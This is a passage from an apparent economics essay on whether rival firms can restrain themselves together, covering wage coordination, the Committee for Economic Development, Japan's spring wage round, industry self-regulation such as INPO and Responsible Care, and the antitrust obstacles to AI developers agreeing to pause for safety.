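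Calmfors thought foreign trade would weaken the case against industry bargaining. An industry that faces strong foreign competition can't pass on its costs, even if all its domestic firms act together. This is also why Sweden and several other countries let manufacturing set the wage increases that other industries follow. But national bargaining restrains wages less in an open economy, because import prices don't rise with domestic wages.

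### What later evidence found

The OECD acted on this theory in 1994. It considered full centralisation impossible and advised countries to move wage bargaining from industries towards firms. Denk and colleagues report that later studies gave the hump little support. Coordination of wage claims across industries seemed to matter more, and industries can coordinate without a single national negotiation.

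Their own analysis covers 35 countries from 1980 to 2016. Countries with coordinated bargaining had higher employment and lower unemployment than those where each firm bargained alone. Countries with strong industry agreements but little coordination had employment levels between the two, and about the same unemployment as those with firm-level bargaining. On this evidence, firm-level bargaining is no better for jobs than uncoordinated industry bargaining, and may be worse.

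The comparison accounts for other reforms and for lasting differences between countries, but Denk and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof of cause and effect. The evidence that firm-level bargaining performs poorly comes from changes in just three countries: Britain, Ireland and New Zealand. Wider coverage by wage agreements was associated with lower employment, which offsets some of the advantage of coordination. Centralised systems that left firms little freedom tended to have slower productivity growth in industries where wage agreements covered most workers.

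Denk and colleagues found that where coordination works well, employers' associations strongly support it because it has moderated wage growth, and unions support it because it has kept employment high. This fits the Swedish and Dutch cases and suggests why employers have so rarely used wage coordination to keep wages up. Wage restraint lowers each member's wage bill as well as helping the group, while raising pay requires every member to spend more in the hope of better sales.

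Calmfors observed that centralised bargaining was most common in the Nordic countries and Austria, and considered it unworkable in large economies because big coalitions are hard to hold together. Employers in small trading countries have good reason to put competitiveness ahead of domestic spending. American employers depend far more on domestic consumers but have mostly set wages firm by firm.

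## Have business coalitions ever planned for high demand?

American employers mostly set wages firm by firm, but during the Second World War many of them worried that demand would fall after the war, when the military orders that had ended the Depression stopped. No firm could solve this problem alone. In September 1942 a group of businessmen founded the Committee for Economic Development (CED) to persuade firms across the country to plan for higher output and more jobs after the war. Japanese employers' leaders adopted a similar aim in 2013, when they began to speak of a "virtuous cycle" in which higher pay leads to more spending and higher profits.

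### Plans for 50 million jobs

Paul Hoffman, president of the carmaker Studebaker, chaired the Committee for Economic Development (CED). TIME's 1943 cover story *POSTWAR* traces the committee to plans that Hoffman and a friend merged with those of a business council advising the Secretary of Commerce, Jesse Jones. The government therefore helped start it, but firms paid for it and no law required them to join.

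Hoffman thought that private industry would have to employ about 50 million people after the war, and that a return to 1940 output could leave up to 15 million out of work. He wanted firms to produce 40 percent more than they had in 1940.

The American Historical Association's *What Will Your Town Be Like?* (1945), a pamphlet for soldiers, explains how the local committees worked. Each one counted the jobs in its town in 1940, the jobs there at the time, and the jobs that employers planned for after the war. If employers planned fewer jobs than the number of people who would want work, the committee knew how many more jobs it had to find. The national office set no targets, but it sent local chairmen advice on how firms could "plan boldly". By October 1945 there were more than 2,900 local committees with 60,000 members.

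Such a survey would change nothing in the layoff trap, because holding back costs a firm the same whatever its rivals do. Expansion after a war is closer to the coordination game. A shopkeeper who expects the town's factories to hire has a reason to enlarge the shop, and a factory owner who expects shops and households to buy has a reason to hire. A believable survey of everyone's plans could give them all the confidence to go ahead.

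In Peoria, Illinois, the CED's first test city, employers planned for 30 percent more workers than in 1940. TIME reported that the committee had to leave each company's plan out of its published survey as a trade secret. A shopkeeper could use the total to estimate how many customers to expect, but nobody could check later which firms had done what they promised.

The committee's researchers came close to describing the demand effect in *Toward More Jobs and More Freedom* (1945). They explained that when a manufacturer's sales fall, it cuts output, buys less from other firms and employs fewer people, so incomes fall and sales drop further. They also argued that business as a whole does best when firms pass on much of the gain from higher productivity through lower prices and higher wages. "We cannot rely on good will alone, or even on enlightened self-interest," they added. Their remedies,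 though, were more competition and rules against the abuse of monopoly power. They told businessmen that their primary responsibility was to make a profit, and did not ask anyone to pay higher wages than the business justified.

The CED's stated purpose was thus to support demand, but it asked firms only for expansion they expected to be profitable. Its founders also had a political motive. Hoffman said that if industry did not supply the jobs, the public would rightly insist that the government do so. *Committee for Economic Development, extract from The Powers That Be*, Powerbase's excerpt from a book on corporate influence, likewise reports that the founders feared both another depression and the plans other groups might propose if business had none.

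### Did the plans cause the boom?

The depression did not come. *¿Quién le teme al pleno empleo?* (Espasa, 2026) notes that the government counted 1.58 million unemployed in November 1945, against official forecasts of 5 to 8 million. The Cato Institute, a free-market research centre, attributes this to a revival of private spending that more than made up for deep cuts in government spending.

The CED's members had planned for such a revival, but households had their own reasons to spend, having earned well during the war while cars and appliances were unavailable. Coolidge Review's *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* calls this pent-up demand the most widely accepted explanation for the revival, and President Truman's economic advisers were already offering it in December 1946. Firms facing queues of customers with savings would have expanded even without a local committee.

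The committees may still have sped up the change from making weapons to making consumer goods, the least TIME had hoped for from them. This is hard to test because almost every town of 10,000 people or more had a committee, leaving few without one for comparison. Towns where business was already confident may also have organised more readily.

The CED probably influenced governments more than it influenced firms' payrolls. The Conference Board, a business research body that now includes the CED, lists the Marshall Plan among the committee's early achievements. Hoffman left Studebaker to run the plan, an American programme that helped rebuild Europe. The plan supported demand by using public money to pay for European orders from American factories.

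### The General Motors strike

General Motors had joined the 1929 promise to Hoover not to start cutting wages, partly to maintain the country's consuming power. In autumn 1945 Walter Reuther, who led the United Auto Workers' members at the company, used much the same argument to ask for a 30 percent raise.

The figure was based on the loss of wartime overtime pay. A worker on a 48-hour week, with time and a half for the last eight hours, earned 52 hours' pay, so earning as much in a 40-hour week took a 30 percent raise. Reuther also wanted the company to leave its prices alone, so that the money would come out of profits, and he offered to accept less if the company could prove it couldn't afford the full raise. According to TIME's *National Affairs*, he warned that unless workers' incomes stayed at wartime levels, they could not buy what industry could produce, and a depression would follow.

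The company's president, Charles Wilson, replied that the raise would require drastic price increases. Workers elsewhere would then demand the same raise, he said, farmers would want higher prices, and prices would rise overall. He suggested a 45- or 48-hour week instead, which would raise both output and pay. Each man cited an effect on people outside the company that favoured his own side.

GM refused to discuss the wider economy in bargaining. History Matters' *GM Rejects Reuther's Call to "Open the Books"* reprints minutes in which Reuther said the union was fighting to hold prices and increase purchasing power. Harry Coen, a personnel manager, told him to talk about money for his members and "let the labor statesmanship go to hell for a while". When another union official brought up car prices, Coen told him they were none of his business.

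Some 320,000 workers stayed out for 113 days, according to Minchin's *A Broad Battle*. Investigators appointed by Truman concluded that the company could pay 19.5 cents more an hour without raising prices. The American Prospect (2023) ranks this finding as the most consequential help any administration has given to strikers. In March 1946 the union settled for 18.5 cents, somewhat more than half of what it had asked for, and won no say over prices.

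A raise paid out of idle profits can add to total spending, as Reuther argued, but consumers were not short of money in 1946. Prices rose by about 18 percent as the government lifted price controls, so Wilson's warning about inflation proved more accurate than Reuther's about depression. Any extra sales would also have gone mostly to firms other than General Motors.

### Business and the Full Employment Bill

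While Reuther was pressing General Motors, Congress was debating whether the government should guarantee enough demand. James Murray, a Democratic senator from Montana, had introduced the Full Employment Bill in January 1945. It declared that Americans who were able to work and looking for work had a right to a job, and required the president to estimate each year how much spending would be needed for full employment.

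If full employment required $200 billion of spending and officials expected households, firms and governments to spend $190 billion, the president would first have to propose laws to encourage private spending. If these weren't enough, he would have to propose federal spending to close the $10 billion gap. The bill's supporters tried to reassure business by making deficits the last resort and giving public works to private contractors. The Senate passed an amended version by 71 votes to 10.

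Many business organisations still opposed the bill. Ralph Robey, the chief economist of the National Association of Manufacturers, pointed out that even small errors in such large totals would involve colossal sums. This was a serious objection, since a 5 percent error in the example's forecast is as big as the gap. The vice-president of a New York business association warned that a gloomy official forecast could frighten firms into investing less and so come true. Associated Industries of Rhode Island (1945) thought the bill would destroy private enterprise and lead to National Socialism.

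The CED took no position on the bill. It recommended a presidential commission and a joint committee of Congress instead, and argued that a government of limited powers could not promise jobs for everybody. Ralph Flanders, who chaired its research committee, personally supported the bill's purposes but wanted to remove the long-range forecasts.

Opponents in the House weakened the bill, and the Employment Act of 1946 contained no right to a job. It committed the government to promote "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power", in the words of EBSCO's *Employment Act*, and created the Council of Economic Advisers.

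### Kalecki on why business might refuse higher profits

When private spending is too low, a government that borrows and spends raises firms' combined profits, just as owners' own spending does in Kalecki's equation. This gave business a reason to welcome a law that guaranteed demand, but big business opposed such spending in the 1930s in the United States, France and pre-Hitler Germany. Kalecki tried to explain why in his 1943 essay *Political Aspects of Full Employment*.

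One of Kalecki's reasons concerned the power of business over governments. If jobs depend on private investment, and investment depends on confidence, a government has to avoid anything that upsets business. A government that can create jobs through its own purchases has less to worry about. He thought this was why business insisted on balanced budgets.

Business leaders also disliked what the government would spend the money on. Public works such as schools and roads did not compete with private firms, but only so many are useful, and a government might go on to nationalise transport or power companies. Subsidies for ordinary people's consumption would not compete with anyone, but Kalecki believed that business opposed them even more strongly because they offended the principle that people should earn their living.

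Kalecki's best-known reason concerns lasting full employment. When other jobs are easy to find, workers do not fear dismissal, and employers lose their main means of discipline. He expected strikes and political tension, but not lower profits, because firms would probably pass higher wages on in prices, at the expense of people living on fixed interest. But he argued that business leaders valued "discipline in the factories" and political stability more than profits.

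Kalecki expected business to accept public investment in a slump, then demand cuts once the boom had made workers confident, which would bring on the next slump. He called this a political business cycle and thought something like it had happened in the United States in 1937–38, when the government sharply reduced its deficit, the economy went into a slump, and the government increased spending again.

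The debate of 1945 partly supports him. The warning about frightened investors was the confidence argument he had described two years earlier. Espasa also finds that opponents attacked the bill's political dangers more often than they denied that it could produce jobs, and counts racial discrimination and the wish to preserve labour discipline among their motives. But many opponents seem to have believed what they said about inflation, debt and state power, and some of those dangers were real.

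Firms could also dislike full employment without putting discipline above profit. Employers see their own workers leave for better-paid jobs and have to raise wages to replace them, but they do not see which of their sales come from the wages other firms pay. If all the members of a trade association reason this way, the association will oppose a policy that would make most of them richer. Keynes thought employers who hoped for a general wage cut were making the same mistake.

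### When business supports stimulus

Business has backed stimulus often enough to rule out the simplest reading of Kalecki, that business always resists it. In 1947 the CED proposed tax rates that would produce a small surplus at high employment and let the budget run into deficit when the economy weakened. In 1963 Henry Ford II, the grandson of Ford's founder, helped lead a business committee that supported a large tax cut, which Congress passed the next year although the budget was already in deficit.

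Kalecki predicted that business would prefer tax cuts, because they leave the decision to invest with firms. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported the 2009 stimulus, which included public works and higher unemployment benefits, and the much larger relief law of March 2020. Both laws subsidised ordinary people's consumption, the kind of spending Kalecki had expected business to resist most.

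The Chamber's position in May 2021 fits his argument better. Employers were complaining that they could not find staff, and the Chamber called for an end to the extra $300 a week that the federal government was adding to unemployment benefits. Business had accepted the payments when it lacked customers, but opposed them once it was short of workers. A firm that cared only about filling its own vacancies would have behaved the same way, so the case does not show that employers wanted discipline for its own sake.

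Swedish employers tolerated full employment for decades, partly because central bargaining with the unions restrained wages. This suggests that businesses object to full employment mainly because of labour costs.

### Japan's spring wage round

Japanese unions negotiate mostly with single companies, but since the 1950s they have presented their demands together each spring, in a round called the *shunto*. Large manufacturers usually settle first, and smaller firms use those settlements as a guide. The union confederation Rengo coordinates the demands, and Keidanren, the federation of big business, advises employers.

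A typical settlement combines a regular raise with a rise in base pay. The regular raise moves workers up the company's pay scale as they get older, and costs the firm little overall if highly paid older workers retire while young ones join. The rise in base pay lifts the whole scale, so it increases the total wage bill.

After a banking crisis in the late 1990s, Japanese prices stagnated or fell for years. Unions accepted frozen base pay in return for secure jobs. If one firm raised base pay and its competitors did not, it could not recover the cost by raising prices, because customers expected steady prices and would go to a competitor. The raise would also be hard to reverse in a bad year, so firms with money to spare preferred one-off bonuses. Because wages did not grow, household spending did not grow either, which gave firms another reason not to raise prices. These conditions, with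 interest rates already close to zero, were the ones in which higher wages across the economy were most likely to increase total sales.

In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe began asking business leaders in person to raise pay. His government brought employers and unions together for talks and gave tax credits to firms whose wage bills grew. Keidanren agreed and encouraged members with good profits to raise wages.

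| Spring round | Average raise in Rengo's final count |
|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | between 1.8% and 2.2% each year |
| 2023 | 3.58% |
| 2024 | 5.10% |
| 2025 | 5.25% |
| 2026 | 5.01% |

The regular raise is about 1.5 percent, so nine years of official appeals produced base pay increases of roughly half a percent a year. That was better than the freeze before 2013 but not enough to start a virtuous cycle.

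Japanese unions won raises of 5.01 percent in 2026, of which base pay accounted for 3.5 points. Unions with fewer than 300 members won 4.69 percent, according to *Japan Unions Clinch 5.01 Pct Wage Hikes in 2026 Shunto* (2026). Adnkronos' *Major Japanese Companies OK 5.37 Pct Pay Increase on Average* (2026) quotes a Keidanren official as saying that "strong wage hikes have taken root". The average raise at the large firms Keidanren surveys was 19,752 yen a month, the highest since comparable figures began in 1976.

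### Why Japanese pay finally rose

Inflation explains the timing much better than the appeals do. Higher import costs pushed consumer prices up by more than 4 percent in the year to January 2023, the fastest rise in four decades, and the first big settlement came that spring. Workers who had tolerated frozen pay while prices were steady now had a reason to demand more. Firms found it easier to agree because their competitors were raising prices too.

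The firms had been in a coordination game. Each kept its wages and prices down because the others did, until a shock from abroad led them all to raise both at once. Years of talk about a virtuous cycle may have made employers more willing to treat the change as lasting, but it had achieved little before the shock.

Firms also had a private reason to raise wages, since they needed to keep staff and Japan's working-age population has been shrinking for decades. Japan Today's *Major Japanese firms agree to raise wages by over 5% for 3rd* (2026) and Dong's *日本"春斗"薪资涨幅连续三年超5%* both attribute the latest settlements to solid profits and efforts to deal with labour shortages.

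Weaker government pressure has so far made little difference to raises. Dong reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government cares less about wage targets than its predecessors did. In 2026 it postponed the target date for a national minimum wage of 1,500 yen an hour from the end of this decade to the first half of the 2030s. Unions still won raises of more than 5 percent that spring, only 0.24 percentage points below the year before.

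For most of this period the raises did not give workers more to spend, because prices rose faster than pay. Real wages began to grow steadily only in January 2026. They rose 1.6 percent in the year to June, when average pay rose 3.4 percent and prices 1.9 percent, according to Xinhua's *Japan's real wages rise 1.6 pct in June* (2026). Part of the gain came from government measures to hold down petrol and energy prices. In July, Japan Today still described consumer spending as sluggish. By September, real wages were growing faster than at any time since 1997, according to Ziegler's *Arbeitnehmer in Japan profitieren vom stärksten Anstieg der Reallöhne seit 1997* (2026).

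Rengo plans to ask for wage increases of about 6 percent in 2027, according to *Rengo to Seek Wage Hikes of around 6 Pct in 2027 Shunto* (2026). Japanese employers used to freeze base pay when prices were steady and plenty of people were looking for work, but they have not faced those conditions in any spring since 2023.

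## Have rival firms restrained themselves over other shared harms?

Japanese employers began to raise pay together only after rising import prices had given each of them a reason to. Rivals in other industries have sometimes restrained themselves without such a push, when the shared harm was a banking panic or a nuclear accident. How long their restraint lasted depended on whether they could check on one another, what a firm that cheated stood to lose, and what the government threatened to do.

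### Banks that guaranteed one another

Before 1914 the United States had no central bank to lend to other banks in a panic. When depositors rushed to withdraw their money, each bank protected itself by hoarding cash and calling in loans. Borrowers then had to sell securities, prices fell, and every other bank looked weaker.

In 1860 the New York Clearing House, which 52 banks had founded in 1853 to settle their daily payments to one another, began issuing certificates to members short of cash. A member could hand securities to a committee and receive certificates worth up to 75 percent of the securities' value. The other members accepted the certificates as payment, so the bank could keep its cash for depositors. If the bank failed and the securities did not cover the debt, all the members shared the loss.

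Suppose one of fifty equal banks fails owing 75, and its securities now fetch only 50. The other 49 split the 25 shortfall, losing about 0.5 each. Such losses were small, but they gave every clearing house member a reason to care how the others ran their business. The economist Gary Gorton, writing in the 1980s, describes how clearing houses examined members' books, fined them and could expel them. Depositors would probably have taken expulsion as a sign that a bank was insolvent. During a panic, the clearing house published only its members' combined accounts, so the public could not identify the weakest bank, but its committee could still see each bank's accounts.

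The federal government neither ordered these arrangements nor stopped them, although the certificates were legally doubtful. It also tolerated the members' joint decisions to limit cash withdrawals in 1873, 1893 and 1907.

Clearing-house banks cooperated in emergencies but found it harder to do so in ordinary business. After the panic of 1873, a clearing-house committee urged members to stop paying interest on deposits, because interest attracted depositors who withdrew their money at the first alarm. Any bank that kept paying interest would have won its rivals' customers, and the proposal failed.

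The clearing house also had little control over outsiders. In 1903 it told the trust companies, lightly regulated rivals of the banks, to keep more cash if they wanted to use its services, and most of them left. The panic of October 1907 hit the trust companies hardest, starting with the Knickerbocker Trust. The New York banks issued about $100 million in certificates during the panic, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

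### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and turned the public against nuclear power, which hurt every company that ran a reactor. Federal law then also required each of them to contribute up to $5 million per reactor if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's insurance covered.

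By the end of the year the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of the roughly 55 nuclear utilities joined. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's insurer also charges poorly rated plants more.

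Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, since every operator belonged to it and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules.

Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. For years INPO's inspectors criticised the plant's managers with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and its top executives left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, doubts that the industry's pressure would have been enough without the regulator's backing.

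Restraint also cost the utilities little. In the 1980s most were local monopolies that could recover approved costs from their customers, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose sales to one that spent less. But competition may matter less than this suggests. Many American plants later began to sell electricity in competitive markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that their safety had not deteriorated. Those plants had their own financial reason to be careful, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

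### Chemical firms without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. American chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of tougher laws. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme it made a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s. About 180 firms, which made most of the country's industrial chemicals, promised to follow its codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with neighbours. The association relied on firms to report their own progress. It could expel firms that broke the codes but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

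Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Since 1987 the federal government had required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster, and by some estimates more slowly.

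Dirtier firms may have joined because they needed the good reputation more, so a simple comparison of members and non-members could mislead. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger therefore compared members' plants with similar plants whose owners had not joined. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16 percent.

However, the same two economists found in a separate study that the programme cut accidents by more than half. An accident stops production, injures a firm's own workers and brings lawsuits, so better safety routines partly pay for themselves, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Responsible Care seems to have helped firms do what was already partly in their interest.

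### The banks' climate alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, sponsored by the United Nations. They promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to publish targets for 2030. The alliance eventually had more than 140 members. A bank that refused to set targets could lose its membership, but it faced no fine, and any bank could leave at any time.

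Outsiders could read the banks' targets, but it was much harder to check whether a bank had changed its lending. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez checked this in 2024 using euro area loan records. Banks that had made net-zero commitments did not cut lending to the polluting industries they had targeted any more than other banks did, and did not lend more to renewable energy projects.

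American politicians nevertheless treated the alliance as a conspiracy against oil and coal companies. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American members. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and by 7 January the other five had also left. Canada's biggest banks followed. The remaining members loosened their commitments in April 2025, HSBC and other European banks left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

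The departures came close together, as the wage cuts of October 1931 had, and the cause is unclear for the same reason. Each bank may have stayed only while the others did, or the election may have given them all the same reason to leave.

### When restraint lasts

| | Firms | Could others see a breach? | Penalty | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Clearing House | 50 to 60 banks | Yes, its committee examined the books | Fines or expulsion | Tolerated it |
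| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | About 55 utilities | Yes, through inspections | Embarrassment and dearer insurance | Could close plants |
| Responsible Care | About 180 companies | Emissions yes, following the codes no | Expulsion, unused | Might pass tougher laws |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 43 to about 140 banks | Targets yes, lending only in part | Removal | Investigated members |

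The banks and the nuclear operators paid for one another's failures and could inspect one another. The chemical companies and the climate alliance could do little to a member that did nothing. The two lasting arrangements also had fewer members, but size cannot fully explain why they lasted, since the climate alliance started out no larger.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar pattern among people who share fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she reported that the arrangements that lasted for generations usually had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. The clearing house had all of these for its members, but the trust companies could leave.

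Restraint could last without active state involvement, as the clearing house shows, but a private inspector usually needs the backing of someone with the power to punish. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to a proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The proposal's supporters compare the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

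Firms that wanted to protect demand would be in a worse position than any of these industries. A reactor accident happens at a known plant on a known day, but the sales lost through a layoff are spread over thousands of firms. A shopkeeper can't tell whether the customers who stopped coming lost their jobs, moved away or found a cheaper shop. Even if employers agreed to share the loss as the New York banks did, nobody could work out who had caused it.

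### When holding back is a cartel

Competition law adds another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back is often illegal. On 6 July 2023, during a price war, 16 carmakers in China, including Tesla and BYD, signed a pledge at an industry conference in Shanghai, with industry ministry officials present. Among other things, they promised not to disrupt fair competition with "abnormal" prices. Two days later the carmakers' association deleted the reference to prices, saying it violated China's Anti-Monopoly Law. The price war continued, and in May 2025 BYD cut prices on more than 20 models. The government then summoned the carmakers and told them to stop, which it could legally do.

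In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means firms cannot defend them. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are among these.

Courts have occasionally been more lenient in hard times. In March 1933, three months before Congress suspended antitrust law for firms that followed industry codes, the Supreme Court let 137 coal producers sell through a single agency, partly because their industry was in such distress. In 1940 it ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies argued that they were ending ruinous competition and that officials had known about the plan. The Court rejected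 both defences and added that tacit approval from government employees gave no immunity. Employers who hold back at an official's request are therefore taking a legal risk.

A good cause is not much of a legal defense either. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. An agreement among employers not to lay off staff would rest on a similar claim, that competition in cutting costs is bad for everybody, and courts would probably reject it too.

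European law is a little more flexible, allowing some agreements if buyers get a fair share of the benefit and enough competition remains. On that basis the European Commission in 1999 let makers of washing machines agree to stop producing their least efficient models, which saved buyers money on electricity. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A pact to keep jobs would be hard to defend under this test, because workers and other firms would get the benefit while buyers paid higher prices.

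Bargaining with a union is the main lawful way for American employers to agree on such restraints, since antitrust law largely exempts it. In early 2025, employers at Atlantic and Gulf coast ports signed a six-year contract with the dockworkers' union that bans fully automated equipment and protects jobs when employers bring in other machines. The exemption has limits, as the *Pennington* coal case showed, and it doesn't help employers whose workers have no union.

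### AI developers and competition law

AI developers have run into the same law over agreements to slow their work for safety. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) pointed out that cooperation to make AI safer is in tension with laws that protect competition between companies. The problem became urgent in 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said it would probably slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same.

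Felstead sorts possible arrangements by how firmly they bind the companies. A developer that decides for itself whether to pause faces little legal risk, because a violation requires an agreement. A formal pact to pause could be illegal per se as a limit on output. Contracts that each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses, fall in between. Felstead observes that commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating make a pause effective but also prove that the companies had an agreement. Much the same features kept the New York banks together.

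In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to deal with this. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. The listed risks include weapons, theft by hostile states, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. If sued, companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address the stated risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

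Job losses and falling demand are not on the list. Only an "insubstantial" part of an agreement could serve any other purpose, so developers who slowed down partly to protect employment might lose the exemption altogether.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers in democratic countries should agree on limits to the speed of AI progress and that some of this coordination would need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said there was no need to wait for an exemption.

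On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down that made their subscriptions less valuable. The case is built entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, which in the layoff trap is the one kind of restraint that is never profitable.

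Officials showed little enthusiasm for an exemption. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called himself "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could shield them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan a cartel. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging".

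Amazon's support for a higher minimum wage raised the same suspicion, and the developers' public statements cannot settle it any more than Amazon's could.

Many antitrust specialists think existing law leaves AI developers enough room to cooperate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about this in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, such as letters saying in advance whether officials would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more together than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has pointed to airlines, which may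 share sensitive information when it concerns safety.

But agreeing to build less goes well beyond sharing information. The agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors and in February 2026 asked for comments on whether to replace them, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with anyone. Filene reached a similar view about wages in the 1930s.

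### Owners with shares in nearly every firm

Azar and Vives theorize that large investment funds could produce restraint without any agreement between firms, because the funds own shares in nearly every company. To do so, the funds would have to influence managers.

The best-known evidence that rival firms restrain themselves comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) compared American routes where competing airlines shared many shareholders with routes where they shared fewer. They estimated that tickets cost 3 to 7 percent more than they would have under separate ownership. Part of the evidence came from BlackRock's purchase of a rival fund manager in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares.

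Other economists dispute the result. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022 and concluded that the airlines' market shares, not their shareholders, explained the pattern. Airlines with a large share of a route charge more regardless of who owns them, and the original study's measure of common ownership also depended on market shares. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with ordinary competition than with manufacturers serving their common owners.

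Even if the airline result is right, higher fares are the opposite of what workers would want. Antonio Falato, Hyunseob Kim and Till von Wachter used census records on American workplaces from 1982 to 2015 and found that employment and wages fell at a company's workplaces when large institutional investors bought bigger stakes in it. These investors may have cared about the value of each company separately, or they may have been diversified owners who still gained more from lower wages than they lost in sales. The evidence on wage-led demand makes the second explanation quite plausible.

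Pollution gives the idea better support, since a diversified fund also owns the companies that climate change will damage. Azar and three colleagues found in 2021 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street concentrated their private talks with managers on companies with high carbon emissions, and that emissions later fell more where the three held larger stakes. Those companies may already have been planning to cut emissions.

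The funds' fees give them little reason to campaign against layoffs. Suppose a fund holds $100 billion of shares and charges its clients 0.05 percent a year. If it persuaded companies to keep more staff and this raised the value of its shares by 1 percent, its clients would gain $1 billion and the fund would collect an extra $500,000 a year. It would have to pay for the campaign out of that extra income, while rival funds with the same shares would gain as much without doing anything.

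A fund that presses many companies to hold back at the same time could also be sued. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output. The funds denied it, but a federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025.

No large fund seems to have publicly opposed a company's layoffs by arguing that they would reduce sales at other companies in its portfolio. The nearest case was in 2022, when investors including Legal & General, one of Britain's largest fund managers, asked the supermarket chain Sainsbury's to commit to paying a living wage to everyone who worked in its shops, including contractors. Legal & General had argued that income inequality was a risk to the whole economy and so to its investments. BlackRock voted against the proposal, which won about 17 percent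 of the votes.

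## Are AI developers and the firms that use AI restraining themselves?

Large funds could in theory object when one company's layoffs threaten sales at others they own, but in 2026 investors were more likely to welcome the cuts. On 26 February the payments company Block announced that it would shrink its staff from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000 and rely on AI tools to run the business. Its shares rose more than 20 percent before the market opened the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

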